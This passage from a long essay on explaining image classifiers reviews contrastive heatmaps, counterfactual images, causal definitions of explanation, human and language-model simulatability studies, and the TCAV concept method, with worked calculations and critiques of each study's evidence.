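| | Husky | Shih-tzu | Shih-tzu minus husky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | 0.70 | 0.10 | −0.60 |
| Eyes and fur pattern masked | 0.30 | 0.35 | +0.05 |
| Nose and legs masked | 0.30 | 0.05 | −0.25 |

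Both masks lower the probability of husky to 0.30, so a test based only on that probability would rate the two heatmaps equally. The contrastive score ranks the first heatmap higher, because the second mask covers the nose and legs and so removes evidence that the two breeds share.

The paper's notation is confusing because the heatmap explains B over A in its definition, but its experiments use A for the class with the highest probability and B for the runner-up from the same group. On either reading, the score subtracts the value for the class that the heatmap is meant to support from the value for the class it is meant to count against. On photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection, with the ResNet-50 network, the best method scored 25.07, a contrastive version of Grad-CAM scored 22.64, and the weakest method scored 13.48. Three of the paper's four authors had helped develop the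 best-scoring method.

Elisha and colleagues want researchers to evaluate heatmaps by the questions users ask, but they ran no tests with people. They rely on earlier work, including Miller's, for the claim that users ask contrastive questions. Their score tests faithfulness by measuring whether masking certain pixels shifts the classifier from one class towards another. It doesn't measure whether someone who looks at the heatmap will understand why the classifier chose husky over shih-tzu.

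That person would still have to work out what the highlighted pixels show. *Interpreting Undesirable Pixels for Image Classification on Black-Box Models* presents a method that finds the small part of an image which, when blurred, most raises the probability of a target class. The network VGG-19 labelled one photograph "tusker" with a probability of 72.1%. With "African elephant" as the target, the method picked out the end of the tusk. The paper infers that the network tells the two classes apart by the length of the tusk. This could be right, but blurring the tip also removes its colour and its point, so the network may be using those instead.

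An early version of the same method gave a different region on every run. According to the paper, the softmax may have caused this, because the search could raise the target's probability by either raising the target's own score or lowering the scores of other classes. Making the search favour one of these gave consistent results.

### Exchanging regions between two images

Peter Lipton's rule is easiest to apply when there are two real cases to compare, such as two runners. In *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019) provide a second case by pairing the image with a photograph that the network assigns to the foil. In one example, the network classifies a bird as a crested auklet, and the foil is red-faced cormorant. The method looks for the fewest regions of the auklet photograph that would have to look like regions of the cormorant photograph for the network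 to classify the bird as a cormorant.

The exchange takes place inside the network. Goyal and colleagues trained a VGG-16 network on photographs of 200 bird species. Before it computes class scores, the network turns each photograph into a 7 by 7 grid of cells, each holding 512 values. The method copies one cell from the cormorant's grid over one cell of the auklet's grid, runs the rest of the network and records the probability of "cormorant". It tries all 49 × 49 = 2,401 possible exchanges and keeps the one that raises this probability most. It then repeats the search with the remaining cells until "cormorant" has a higher probability than "auklet". This may not find the smallest set of exchanges, but checking every set would take far too long.

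A person sees the two photographs side by side, with a box around the exchanged region in each. For the auklet and the cormorant, the boxes are around the beaks. An ordinary heatmap might also highlight the auklet's crown or slender neck, and Goyal and colleagues expect the two birds to share many such features.

There is good evidence that the method responds to the foil. It chose the same region of the original photograph 78% of the time when Goyal and colleagues used different photographs of the same foil species, and 42% of the time when they changed the foil species. The chosen regions lay on the bird in 97% of cases.

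The pairs of boxes are harder to interpret than the auklet example suggests. Both boxes were on the same part of the bird only 20% of the time, and in one case the method replaced a bird's head with another bird's long legs. It took an average of 5.3 exchanges to change the network's output to a similar species, and 7.4 to change it to a species chosen at random. The paper illustrates its bird results with single exchanges, so the change a viewer sees will often be too small to alter the class. The paper also pastes the exchanged regions together into a composite picture for illustration, but the network classified the altered grid instead.

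Goyal and colleagues then tested whether their explanations could teach 26 graduate students in machine learning to recognise birds. In each session, a student used nine training photographs to learn to tell two species apart, then classified five test photographs from memory. Students who gave a wrong answer during training received one of three kinds of feedback: the two photographs with the exchanged regions highlighted, a Grad-CAM heatmap, or only a statement that they were wrong.

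| Feedback after a wrong answer | Correct on the test |
|---|---|
| Exchanged regions | 78.77% |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | 74.29% |
| No explanation | 71.09% |

The results fall in the order the contrastive view predicts, but the evidence is weak. Goyal and colleagues report that the method beat having no explanation at a confidence level of 87%, below the usual 95%. The level for the comparison with Grad-CAM was only 51%, so chance alone would produce a difference this large about half the time. The researchers say this comparison needs further study. In a smaller experiment, nine people who knew nothing about machine learning scored 72.4% with the exchanged regions and 61.7% without an explanation. That comparison did not include Grad-CAM. Both experiments measured how well people had learned about birds, and someone could do well on the test without knowing how the network works.

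### Generated counterfactual images

Peter Lipton thinks that comparing two cases is usually a substitute for a comparison we cannot make. If Smith has a disease and Jones does not, we would rather compare Smith with Smith as he would have been without the disease. This is nearly possible for an image, because a program can make a counterfactual version for a person to compare with the original photograph.

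The obvious way to make one is to adjust the pixels directly, using the gradient of the difference between the two class scores. This changes the class very efficiently, but usually shows a person nothing. Suppose that each of the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 photograph runs from 0 to 1, and that the gradient has an average size of 0.001 per value. If the program moves every value by 0.01 in the direction that favours the foil, the difference between the scores shifts by about

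150,528 × 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 1.5

That is roughly five times electric guitar's lead over acoustic guitar, and nobody would notice the change. Researchers call the result an adversarial example. The network assigns the altered image to a new class, so it is technically a counterfactual image, but it differs from the original only by a faint speckle over the whole picture. A person who enlarged the speckle would learn that the network is easy to fool, but not which visual features the network associates with electric guitars.

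In *CDeepEx*, Feghahati, Shelton and colleagues avoid this by allowing only changes that an image generator can produce. A generator is a network that turns a short list of numbers, called a code, into a picture. They train one to produce natural-looking images of the relevant kind, such as handwritten digits, and then look for a code that reproduces the image they want to explain. The generator's copy is never perfect, so the method stores the difference between the copy and the original and adds it back to every picture the generator produces.

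Next, the method looks for the nearest code at which the classifier finds the original class A and the foil B equally likely. If z₀ is the code for the original image, it solves

minimise ‖z − z₀‖², subject to log p(A) = log p(B)

with the further condition that A and B both stay ahead of every other class. Without this condition, the search could end at an image that the classifier would put in some third class. The result lies on the border between A and B, so any further step towards B would change the classifier's answer. The explanation is the difference between this image and the original, with red for what to add and blue for what to remove.

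Feghahati and colleagues applied this to a network that recognised 99% of handwritten test digits correctly. For one image, they asked why the network had classified it as a 4 and not a 9, and the explanation was that the top of the digit was open. Most people would give the same reason. The explanation makes sense to a person because small changes to the code change the pen strokes, whereas small changes to the pixels can produce any pattern. They also report that a network trained to recognise hair colour in fact responded to eye colour, and that other methods did not detect this.

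However, if the classifier is sensitive to a faint texture that the generator cannot draw, the explanation will leave it out and show something more familiar. Feghahati and colleagues accept that people have to see a network through some kind of lens, and argue that a generator distorts less than an explanation in words. Generators have improved since then, and diffusion models, which turn noise into a picture step by step, can do the same job. A better generator can draw more kinds of change, but the explanation is still limited to the changes it can draw.

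A single counterfactual image also shows only one way to change the class. Feghahati and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier may still have faults when the change looks right, although a change that looks wrong does expose one.

### When a set of pixels counts as an explanation

There are usually many differences between an image and its foil. Peter Lipton left open what an explanation should do in that case. Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, offer a definition that allows an image to have several explanations. It comes from a general theory of causes that Halpern helped to develop. They treat the classifier as a small causal system in which the pixels determine the class, and choose a set of images to consider. In plain terms, some pixels, with the values they have, explain the class if they meet three conditions:

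- Fixing these pixels at these values produces the class in every image under consideration, whatever the other pixels are.
- In any of those images that has these values and this class, at least one of the pixels belongs to a group whose joint change would alter the class, and every member of that group is needed.
- No smaller selection from these pixels would meet the first two conditions.

At least one of the images must also have both the pixel values and the class, so that there is something to explain.

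Chockler and Halpern illustrate the definition with an election that can also serve as a tiny classifier. The classifier takes three pixels, A, B and C, and outputs "lit" if at least one of them is on. Turning A on gives "lit" in all eight possible images, so "A is on" meets the first condition. In the image where A and C are on and B is off, switching off either A or C alone leaves the class unchanged, but switching off both changes it. A therefore belongs to a group of the kind the definition requires, and the same reasoning works for every image with A on. An explanation can't be smaller than a single pixel, so "A is on" explains the output. "C is on" is a separate explanation.

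A real photograph can also have several explanations. Chockler and Halpern describe a picture of a cat for which the ears and nose are one explanation, the tail and hind paws another, and the front paws and fur a third. They observe that most tools show only one. A person who sees the ears and nose highlighted might wrongly conclude that the classifier ignored the tail.

Under this definition, an explanation shows why an image is classified as "cat" rather than not "cat", because the definition covers a change to any other class and names no specific foil. But limiting the set of images under consideration can partly substitute for naming one. If the set includes only huskies and shih-tzus, an explanation of "husky" no longer needs pixels that rule out cats or cars, so the third condition removes them. Chockler and Halpern do not apply their definition to this comparison, but it fits their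 reason for letting people choose the set.

Chockler and Halpern use that freedom to explain why a brain scan got the label "no tumour". Tumours are so rare that almost any pixel goes with "no tumour" in almost every scan, so a single pixel could nearly pass as an explanation. They therefore consider scans of patients whom doctors already suspect of having a tumour, and look for pixels that make "no tumour" very likely but not quite certain. The explanation then has to cover all the likely tumour sites, much as a radiologist points to the most suspicious areas and says why each one is harmless. They argue that existing tools cannot do this, because those tools begin by ranking the pixels, and a tumour could be anywhere.

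Finding exact explanations takes too much computation for real images, so the tools have to approximate. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2024) uses a simpler version, in which each pixel is either visible or masked. An explanation is a minimal set of pixels that restores the classifier's original output when all other pixels are masked, so the comparison is with a blank image, not another class.

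A region can be sufficient for the classifier to assign the same class, even with very little confidence. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) gives an example in which the classifier's confidence in the class was only 0.04 for a sufficient region and 0.757 for a larger one. For one ResNet-50, meeting the paper's stricter standard of completeness took 82% of the image, so the explanation left very little out.

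### Whether counterfactual images help people

In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) tested whether counterfactual images help people find out which features a classifier uses. They invented two animals made of eight blocks, Peeky and Stretchy, so that participants would have no prior knowledge of them. The animals differ in the position of their legs, which is sometimes ambiguous. In the training images, ambiguous Stretchies tended to be red and ambiguous Peekies blue, which made colour useful for classifying them. The shape of the blocks was also somewhat correlated with the class, while the background and the animal's posture were not.

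Because a program drew the images, Sixt and colleagues could change one feature at a time and see what the classifier did. Changing the legs reversed its answer for 41.7% of images, changing the colour for 7.1%, and changing the block shape for 3.9%.

The classifier was an unusual network that can run backwards, so it needed no separate generator to produce images. It turns an image into a list of features z, and its score is w · z + b. Adding a multiple of w to z raises the score by a known amount, and the network then runs in reverse to turn the new features into an image. Participants saw rows of pictures in which an animal changed gradually from one class towards the other.

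Of 240 participants, all with a university degree, 192 gave usable answers. One group saw the counterfactual images. A second saw concepts, which highlighted regions that the network treated alike across images. The third saw only a grid of 50 images sorted by the classifier's score, with no explanation. Everyone then judged whether each of five features was relevant to the classifier.

| Correct answers | Sorted images | Counterfactual images | Concepts |
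|---|---|---|---|
| All features | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |
| Legs (relevant) | 85.9% | 100.0% | 45.8% |
| Colour (relevant) | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Block shape (relevant) | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
| Background (irrelevant) | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| Posture (irrelevant) | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |

Overall, the counterfactual images were not significantly better than the sorted images. This is disappointing for such an elaborate method, since anyone who can run a classifier can sort its images by score. Participants who saw concepts scored below the 50% expected from guessing.

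The results for single features are more encouraging, although Sixt and colleagues had not planned these comparisons. Counterfactual images helped people notice colour, the feature that was hardest to find in the sorted images. Many participants expected a relevant feature to hold in every image, so they ruled out colour when they saw a blue Stretchy. A row in which one animal turns from blue to red as its class changes makes that mistake less likely.

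The same pictures misled some people about the background. Its colour shifted slightly along each row, by 0.045 on a scale where the legs moved by 0.662. Of the 21 participants who mentioned the shift, 12 concluded that the background was relevant, and the other nine thought the change too small to matter. Sixt and colleagues count "relevant" as a mistake, because changing the background did not consistently raise or lower the classifier's score. But changing it reversed the classifier's answer for 2.6% of images, not far below the 3.9% for block shape, which they count as relevant. The participants had to choose between "relevant" and "irrelevant", and they could not tell from the pictures how much each change had contributed.

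## The view that understanding means predicting the classifier

Some researchers think that understanding a classifier means being able to predict what it will do with a picture you haven't seen yet. Sixt and colleagues asked people an easier question, which was what features of an invented animal mattered to a classifier.

On this view, someone who understands the wolf and husky classifier from LIME's study would expect it to label a husky on a ski slope a wolf, and a wolf in a summer forest a husky. Such predictions are easy to score because researchers can compare them with the classifier's output, without having to judge whether an explanation looks reasonable.

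Simulatability is the usual name for how well a person can predict a classifier's output after studying explanations of it. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe two ways to test it. In forward simulation, people get an explanation and an input and predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, they also get the output and say what would have to change for the model to give a different one. Shown a husky on grass, for example, they might say that adding snow would change the label to "wolf". *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) defines counterfactual simulation slightly differently, as predicting the output for an input that someone has already altered.

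Doshi-Velez and Kim stress that people should predict the model's output "regardless of the true output". Otherwise anyone who can tell a wolf from a husky could predict an accurate classifier's output by naming the animal.

### Explanations as rules

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, build prediction into the definition of an explanation, which they call "a rule that predicts the response of a black box" to certain inputs. Their first example is a classifier that says whether a photograph shows a robin. One rule is that it says yes exactly when there is a robin in the picture. The rule's faithfulness depends on how often it is wrong:

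error = probability that the rule fails on an image drawn from the chosen range

For a good classifier this error is small, and anyone can understand the rule. But people learn nothing new from it if they already knew that the classifier's makers trained it on robins. A more informative rule is that rotating the photograph does not change the answer. The larger the maximum angle this rule covers, the more informative it is. If that angle is zero, the rule is true of every classifier and so gives no information about this one. Fong and Vedaldi therefore want rules that are accurate, simple and as informative as possible, and they point out that a program can search for such rules automatically.

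A heatmap can also be a rule of this kind, though only for images close to the one it explains. Simonyan and colleagues' gradient map comes from a weighted sum that predicts how the score will respond to small changes. Fong and Vedaldi point out that if the classifier is itself a weighted sum, the gradient is the same for every image, so a robin and an empty sky would get the same heatmap. They trace the problem to the fact that the gradient describes any small change to any pixel, whereas the viewer wants to know what would happen if part of the picture were missing. In a weighted sum, setting a pixel to zero removes its weight multiplied by its value from the score, and that product differs from image to image.

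Their method therefore looks for the smallest region whose blurring makes the target class's score drop sharply. Anyone can check the resulting heatmap by blurring that region. For a photograph that a network labelled "chocolate sauce", the method highlighted a spoon and not the jar of sauce. Fong and Vedaldi then blurred each by hand, and blurring the spoon lowered the score more. They suspect that the training images for this class contain more spoons than jars. For a photograph of a truck, a different method had highlighted the back bumper. Blurring the bumper raised the probability of "truck" from 0.717 to 0.850, so a viewer who relied on that heatmap would have predicted a change in the wrong direction.

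A rule can predict a network's behaviour accurately but apply only to images that no camera would produce. For example, in early versions of the search, the program found masks that stopped the network from recognising objects by drawing faint swirls along the rim of a cup or sharp marks across the sky. Fong and Vedaldi wanted to describe the network under normal conditions, so they required the masks to be smooth and to keep working when shifted slightly.

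They don't test whether a person can use any of these rules. They assume that a simple rule will be easier to understand, and measure only how well it predicts.

### A score for people

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) say in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* that a person understands the rules a model uses if they can use those rules to predict its output correctly. The thesis *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) repeats this definition. On this definition, an explanation is useful to the extent that it makes people better at predicting the model's output.

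Each participant in their experiments went through three rounds. In a round, they studied five images along with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new images. Some participants saw a heatmap with each of the images they studied, and others saw only the image and the answer. The score for a type of explanation, which Colin and colleagues call its utility, is

utility = accuracy of people trained with explanations / accuracy of people trained without them

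A value above 1 means that the explanations helped. For Grad-CAM, with a classifier of wolves and huskies, the calculation goes as follows.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with Grad-CAM | 77.6% | 85.7% | 84.1% |
| Trained without explanations | 55.7% | 66.2% | 62.9% |
| Ratio | 1.39 | 1.29 | 1.34 |

The three ratios average about 1.34, which is the overall utility that Colin and colleagues report. In plain percentages, Grad-CAM added about 21 points.

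The participants saw no heatmaps while making their predictions, so they had to learn a rule from the images they studied and apply it to new ones. If they had seen heatmaps during the test, an attribution method that coloured the whole image red for "wolf" and blue for "husky" would have let them get every answer right without learning anything about the classifier. They could look back at the five studied images, so the test did not depend much on memory.

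Heatmaps might also help just by making people look harder at the pictures. To check this, Colin and colleagues gave a control group maps that mark whatever is visually conspicuous in an image and are computed without using the classifier. This group scored slightly below the people who saw no maps in two of the three experiments, and marginally above them in the other. Colin and colleagues conclude that a wrong explanation is worse than none, but these mixed results are weak evidence for that. The results do at least suggest that Grad-CAM did not help just by increasing attention.

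They also showed each person only one type of explanation, so practice with another type could not affect the results. In the experiments with animals, they made sure that half of the classifier's answers were wrong, so a participant who simply named the animal would score 50%.

Colin and colleagues collected data from 1,150 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and analysed 242, 240 and 241 of them in the three experiments. The rest apparently failed the screening, which included a practice round of using heatmaps to predict a cat classifier's output. The results therefore come from attentive people who had already shown they could read a heatmap, and an ordinary user might get less out of one.

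### Wolves, leaves and foxes

The experiments covered six attribution methods, with about 30 people for each. The methods were Grad-CAM, occlusion (covering parts of the image), the plain gradient map and three variations on the gradient. SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of many noisy copies of an image. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, and gradient × input multiplies each gradient by the value of its pixel.

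| Utility | Wolves and huskies | Leaves | Kit and red foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Gradient map | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Control map | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

The wolf-and-husky classifier relied on the background, as did the one in LIME's study. Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad all gave a statistically significant improvement over the baseline. This is better evidence than LIME's study provided, because these participants had to apply what they had learned, and there was a comparison group.

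The leaves came from two plant families, Betulaceae and Celastraceae, which Colin and colleagues chose because people can't separate them by the shape of the leaf. The network had found some way of telling them apart, and the study tested whether people with no training in botany could learn it from heatmaps. They learned a little, and the gradient map, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients beat the baseline significantly.

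The gradient map was joint last for wolves and joint first for leaves. Colin and colleagues think the size of the features explains this. The leaf network seems to use the veins or the edge of the leaf, and a gradient map shows such fine lines well. When a network uses a large area such as snow, the gradient map breaks it up into scattered specks, and people cannot tell whether the whole area matters or just the specks. If this is right, no method will be best for every classifier, and someone would have to know roughly what kind of feature a network uses before choosing a method to find it.

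The scores in the table can't be compared across columns. People who saw no explanations already predicted the leaf network correctly between 70% and 79% of the time, so even a group that made no mistakes would have had a utility of only about 1.33, below Grad-CAM's score for wolves. The lower scores for leaves therefore partly reflect an easier task. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* uses the difference between the two accuracies instead of their ratio, but a high baseline also limits that difference.

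In their last experiment, Colin and colleagues tested whether heatmaps help people understand a good network's mistakes. They used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and two classes that it often confuses, kit fox and red fox. None of the six methods helped. The gradient map did best, with a utility of 1.00, and the differences between the groups were no larger than chance could produce. They had chosen ImageNet partly because an earlier study found that heatmaps didn't help people with it.

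### What went wrong with the foxes

Colin and colleagues looked at three possible causes. One was that the heatmaps for the foxes did not show what the network relied on. They measured faithfulness by deleting the pixels that a heatmap ranks highest and seeing how quickly the score falls. On this measure, the heatmaps for foxes were no less faithful than the others. Across the experiments, more faithful methods were not more useful, and may have been slightly less so. Colin and colleagues find this alarming because researchers often use deletion scores to decide which methods are better. The result could also mean that deletion scores are a poor measure of faithfulness. Colin and colleagues mention the criticism that such tests favour methods that fill in missing pixels the same way the test does.

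Another possibility was that the heatmaps were too complicated to take in. The researchers roughly measured each heatmap's complexity by how far it could be compressed as a JPEG file. Simpler heatmaps were clearly more useful for wolves, but there was no clear pattern for leaves, and the heatmaps for foxes were not unusually complex.

Colin and colleagues suspect that the heatmaps were less useful for the foxes because the highlighted regions, such as the ears, look alike in both classes. If so, people need to know what the network detects in those regions as well as where they are. They compared the two classes' regions using a program that approximates human judgements of similarity. The more alike the regions were, the less useful the heatmaps were, and for the foxes, every method highlighted very similar regions.

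This is plausible, but the correlation is weaker evidence than it appears. It rests on 18 points (six methods in each of three experiments), and points from the same experiment share images and a classifier. Any other difference between the fox experiment and the other two would also correlate with utility. For example, the wolf classifier followed a rule that fits into one sentence, while the ResNet-50's confusions between foxes may follow no rule that anyone could learn from 15 photographs. In that case, people would have failed with any explanation. The leaf task was also so easy that it limited utility, which distorts comparisons across experiments.

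A better test is to give people the missing information and see whether they improve. Fel, Picard and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the original study, did this with the same three tasks in *CRAFT* (2022). Their method finds patterns that recur in the images a network assigns to a class, shows people examples of each pattern, and marks where it occurs in a given image.

| Utility | Wolves and huskies | Leaves | Kit and red foxes |
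|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| CRAFT, patterns only | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| CRAFT, patterns and their locations | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

This worked very well for wolves, with participants predicting the classifier correctly 97.3% of the time in the second round. But it made no difference for foxes, where the information was most needed by Colin and colleagues' argument. Participants' accuracy on foxes was 49.4% by the last round, which is about chance.

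Fel and colleagues say only that more work is needed on this task. I don't think their result refutes the claim that people failed with the foxes because nobody had told them what the network was detecting, since CRAFT may have found the wrong patterns. It looks for patterns that matter to a class, and the two foxes may share most of these, so people may have needed a contrastive explanation of why the network classified an image as one fox rather than the other. But their result is the best direct test of the claim so far, and it does not support it.

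### Predicting without knowing why

An objection to this view is that people can often predict something without knowing why it happens. For example, someone can use the robin rule to predict a good classifier's output almost perfectly without knowing how the classifier recognises robins.

Showing equal numbers of right and wrong answers prevents that trick, but a person can still hold a false belief that happens to predict well. The classifier in LIME's study answered "wolf" when there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the photograph. A person who thinks it responds to the overall brightness of the picture and a person who thinks it recognises snow will both predict well on ordinary photographs of wolves and huskies, because snow is bright and usually lies on the ground.

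Defenders of the view can reply that such beliefs lead to wrong predictions on less familiar images. If a photograph shows a wolf on dark soil under a white sky, the first person predicts "wolf", but the classifier outputs "husky" because nothing at the bottom of the picture is light. If a photograph shows a husky on pale sand, the second person sees no snow and predicts "husky", but the classifier outputs "wolf" because the sand is light. Only someone who knows that the classifier responds to light areas at the bottom gets both right. The more varied the test images are, the harder it is to predict the classifier's outputs accurately with a false belief.

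I find this reply convincing as far as it goes, but it requires a stricter experiment than the one Colin and colleagues ran. Their participants studied photographs and then predicted the classifier's answers for other photographs of the same kinds of thing. If two features nearly always appear together in such photographs, nobody can tell from them which one the classifier uses, however many there are. An experimenter has to separate the features on purpose, as Sixt and colleagues did with their invented animals. Counterfactual simulation is the more demanding test for the same reason.

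Whoever designs the test also has to decide how unfamiliar the images may be. To predict the classifier for every possible image, a person would need to know practically everything about it, and nobody needs to know that much. With a narrower range, a person may understand the classifier for holiday photographs but not for X-rays. That seems acceptable, but it means that a utility score describes people's understanding of the classifier only on the set of images tested.

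A person may also know why a classifier decides as it does and still be unable to predict its decisions. Suppose the network really does separate the foxes by the width of their ears, and a viewer learns this from a good explanation. The viewer might still misjudge the ears in a blurry photograph taken from the side, and so predict the wrong label. On a strict version of the view, this person has not understood the classifier. Most people would say that the viewer has understood it but has trouble judging the width of the ears.

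A low utility score is therefore hard to interpret. The explanation may have been false, true but unreadable, or true and readable but difficult to apply. Colin and colleagues see an advantage in a single score that penalises both false and unreadable explanations, since either would fail a user. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) also says that simulation tests evaluate faithfulness and intelligibility together. A combined score is useful for choosing between two finished methods, but much less useful to a researcher who wants to know what to fix, as the long argument over the foxes illustrates.

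The view also changes the question a little. Asking why an image got its class is a question about one image, while a utility score measures how well people have learned the classifier's general behavior. If a network classified one photograph as a zebra because of an unusual watermark, a heatmap highlighting the watermark would answer the original question very well, but it would not help anyone predict how the network classifies photographs without one.

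How much this matters depends on why people want the explanation. Some philosophers would use the term "functional understanding" for knowing what a classifier will do without knowing how it does it. That may be all a person needs to decide when to rely on the classifier, but an engineer who has to repair it needs more.

### Language models in place of people

Experiments like these are slow and fairly expensive. Colin and colleagues estimate the cost at about $50 per method per scenario, which is modest for one comparison but adds up for a researcher with dozens of methods and datasets. To save time and money, researchers increasingly use language models in place of human participants.

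Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *ConSim*, did this for explanations of text classifiers, such as one that guesses a person's profession from a short biography. The language model reads a description of the task, studies some examples with the classifier's answers and explanations, and then predicts the classifier's answers for new texts. As in the experiments with people, the new texts come without explanations. With a small commercial model, they ran 24,560 settings for about $7. The ranking of explanation methods was consistent across language models. *ConSim* recommends this as a cheap approximation that can show which human studies would be worth paying for, not as a replacement for them.

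A year later, a team with some of the same members found that the approach has a serious weakness. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, first reproduced the broad ranking of methods. They then gave the language models only the task description and the names of the classes, with no examples and no explanations. The models still predicted the classifier correctly more than 70% of the time on several datasets. Half of the test items were ones the classifier had got wrong, so a model that always gave the true answer would have scored 50%. To reach 70%, it must have matched at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes:

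0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 40% = 70%

The language model was probably classifying the texts itself and making mistakes on some of the same difficult texts as the classifier. Adding explanations usually changed its answers very little. In one comparison, one method's main explanation of the class "dentist" consisted of words such as "Professor" and "Faculty", while another's consisted of words such as "Dentistry" and "teeth". The two methods had the same average score on the group of classes that included dentists.

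*ConSim* anticipated part of this problem and included tests that replaced the class names with labels such as "Class_0", so that the language model could not simply answer from general knowledge. But Poché and colleagues invented a dummy explanation that only states the real name of the predicted class. It contains no information about how the classifier works, yet it beat every genuine method because it revealed which profession "Class_0" stood for. Removing the names from the explanations would not fully solve this, since a synonym would reveal the class just as well.

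The gains from explanations were small but often statistically significant, so these results don't show that language models ignore explanations altogether. The gains were clearest on a dataset of emotions that are hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, where general knowledge helps less. The models were also small by current standards, with at most 15 billion parameters, and ran without step-by-step reasoning. A stronger model might make better use of an explanation, but it might also be even better at solving the task without one. Poché and colleagues recommend testing on more of the classifier's mistakes, on unfamiliar or difficult tasks, and with a dummy explanation that leaks the label, to check whether leaking raises the score.

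Nearly all of this work is on text. Some of it compares the substitutes with people. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), for example, gives the prediction task to both human users and language models. Among the few papers on images, *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) has a program read a description of a single neuron, such as one that responds to desk lamps, and predict which patches of an image will activate it. This tests whether the description is right, but the program predicts activations inside the network rather than a class. *Believing without Seeing* (2025) scores the simulatability of written explanations from models that answer questions about images, after blanking out the predicted answer wherever it appears. It calculates the score from the text alone, so it measures whether the explanation supports the answer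 rather than whether anyone could predict the model's answer about a new image.

The closest case to an image classifier is in *WeNLEX* (Rio-Torto, Cardoso and Teixeira, 2026), which presents a system that writes explanations for a chest X-ray classifier. Its tests include simulatability, with a model that reads images and text replacing the human observer. Training also uses a kind of prediction. The system turns each written explanation back into an X-ray image, and the classifier has to give that image the same diagnosis as the original.

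Explanations can leak the label here too. Some of the doctors' explanations in Rio-Torto and colleagues' collection mention no evidence, such as "Findings most consistent with moderate pulmonary edema." An observer who read that sentence could predict the classifier's diagnosis without looking at the X-ray. The researchers removed the roughly 15% of explanations in which a labelling program could find no evidence, because there was nothing in them to check.

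## The view that an explanation says what the classifier picked up

Fel and colleagues open their paper on CRAFT with a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon that a ResNet-50 had labelled "shovel". A heatmap can show which parts of the photograph raised the score for "shovel", but none of those parts is a shovel, so the viewer still doesn't know why they counted. CRAFT traced the label mainly to two patterns, which Fel and colleagues call "dirt" and "ski pants". Dirt is common in photographs of shovels, and people often wear ski pants to shovel snow from a driveway. The training images probably didn't include an astronaut's trousers, and the network apparently treated them as ski pants.

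On the fourth view of understanding, a highlighted region explains a classification only when a person knows, in terms they already have, which property of the region counted. Hendricks and colleagues give "Filter 2 has a high activation" as an example of an introspection explanation. It is exact but means nothing to most people. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, treat this as a problem of translation. A network's state is a long list of numbers, while people think about stripes, beaks and colours. An explanation has to translate the numbers into such concepts, and they accept that it will never cover every concept a person might have.

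### Testing a concept with example pictures

Kim and colleagues' method, TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), measures whether a concept that the user chooses matters to a class. To find out whether stripes matter to "zebra", it works as follows:

1. The user collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. Neither set has to come from the network's training images.
2. The network processes both sets, and TCAV records the activations, the values that the network computes at one chosen layer.
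3. TCAV trains a simple classifier to separate the two sets of activations with a flat boundary. The direction at right angles to this boundary, towards the striped pictures, is the concept's direction.
4. For each photograph of a zebra, TCAV calculates how the score for "zebra" would respond if the activations moved slightly in that direction.
5. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which the class score would rise.

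If v is the concept's direction, scaled to length 1, and ∇S is the gradient of the class score with respect to the layer's activations, then the result of step 4 is

sensitivity = ∇S · v

This is the same kind of calculation as Simonyan and colleagues' gradient map, but it measures the effect of moving towards a concept rather than of changing a pixel.

A layer with two activations is enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the striped pictures cluster around (5, 6) and the random pictures around (2, 2), with the same spread in every direction. The boundary is then perpendicular to the line between the two clusters. That line runs along (3, 4), and dividing by its length, 5, gives v = (0.6, 0.8). Here are the results for four zebra photographs, with invented gradients.

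| Photograph | Gradient of the "zebra" score | Sensitivity to stripes |
|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.0 |
| B | (1, −0.5) | 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 |
| C | (−1, 2) | −0.6 + 1.6 = 1.0 |
| D | (1, −2) | 0.6 − 1.6 = −1.0 |

The sensitivity is positive for three of the four photographs, so the TCAV score is 0.75. Photograph B counts as much as photograph A, although its score for "zebra" would respond only a tenth as strongly. Kim and colleagues note that one could use the sizes of the sensitivities as well as their signs. The TCAV score also describes the class as a whole, so it doesn't explain why photograph D got its label and may well mislead someone who wants to know.

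Any set of pictures produces a direction, even if the pictures have nothing in common. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure with different random pictures, typically 500 times, and keep a concept only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5. At one layer of a Google network, "dotted" had a high score for "zebra" but failed this test. Among the concepts that passed, "striped" was always the most important.

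### What a concept's direction stands for

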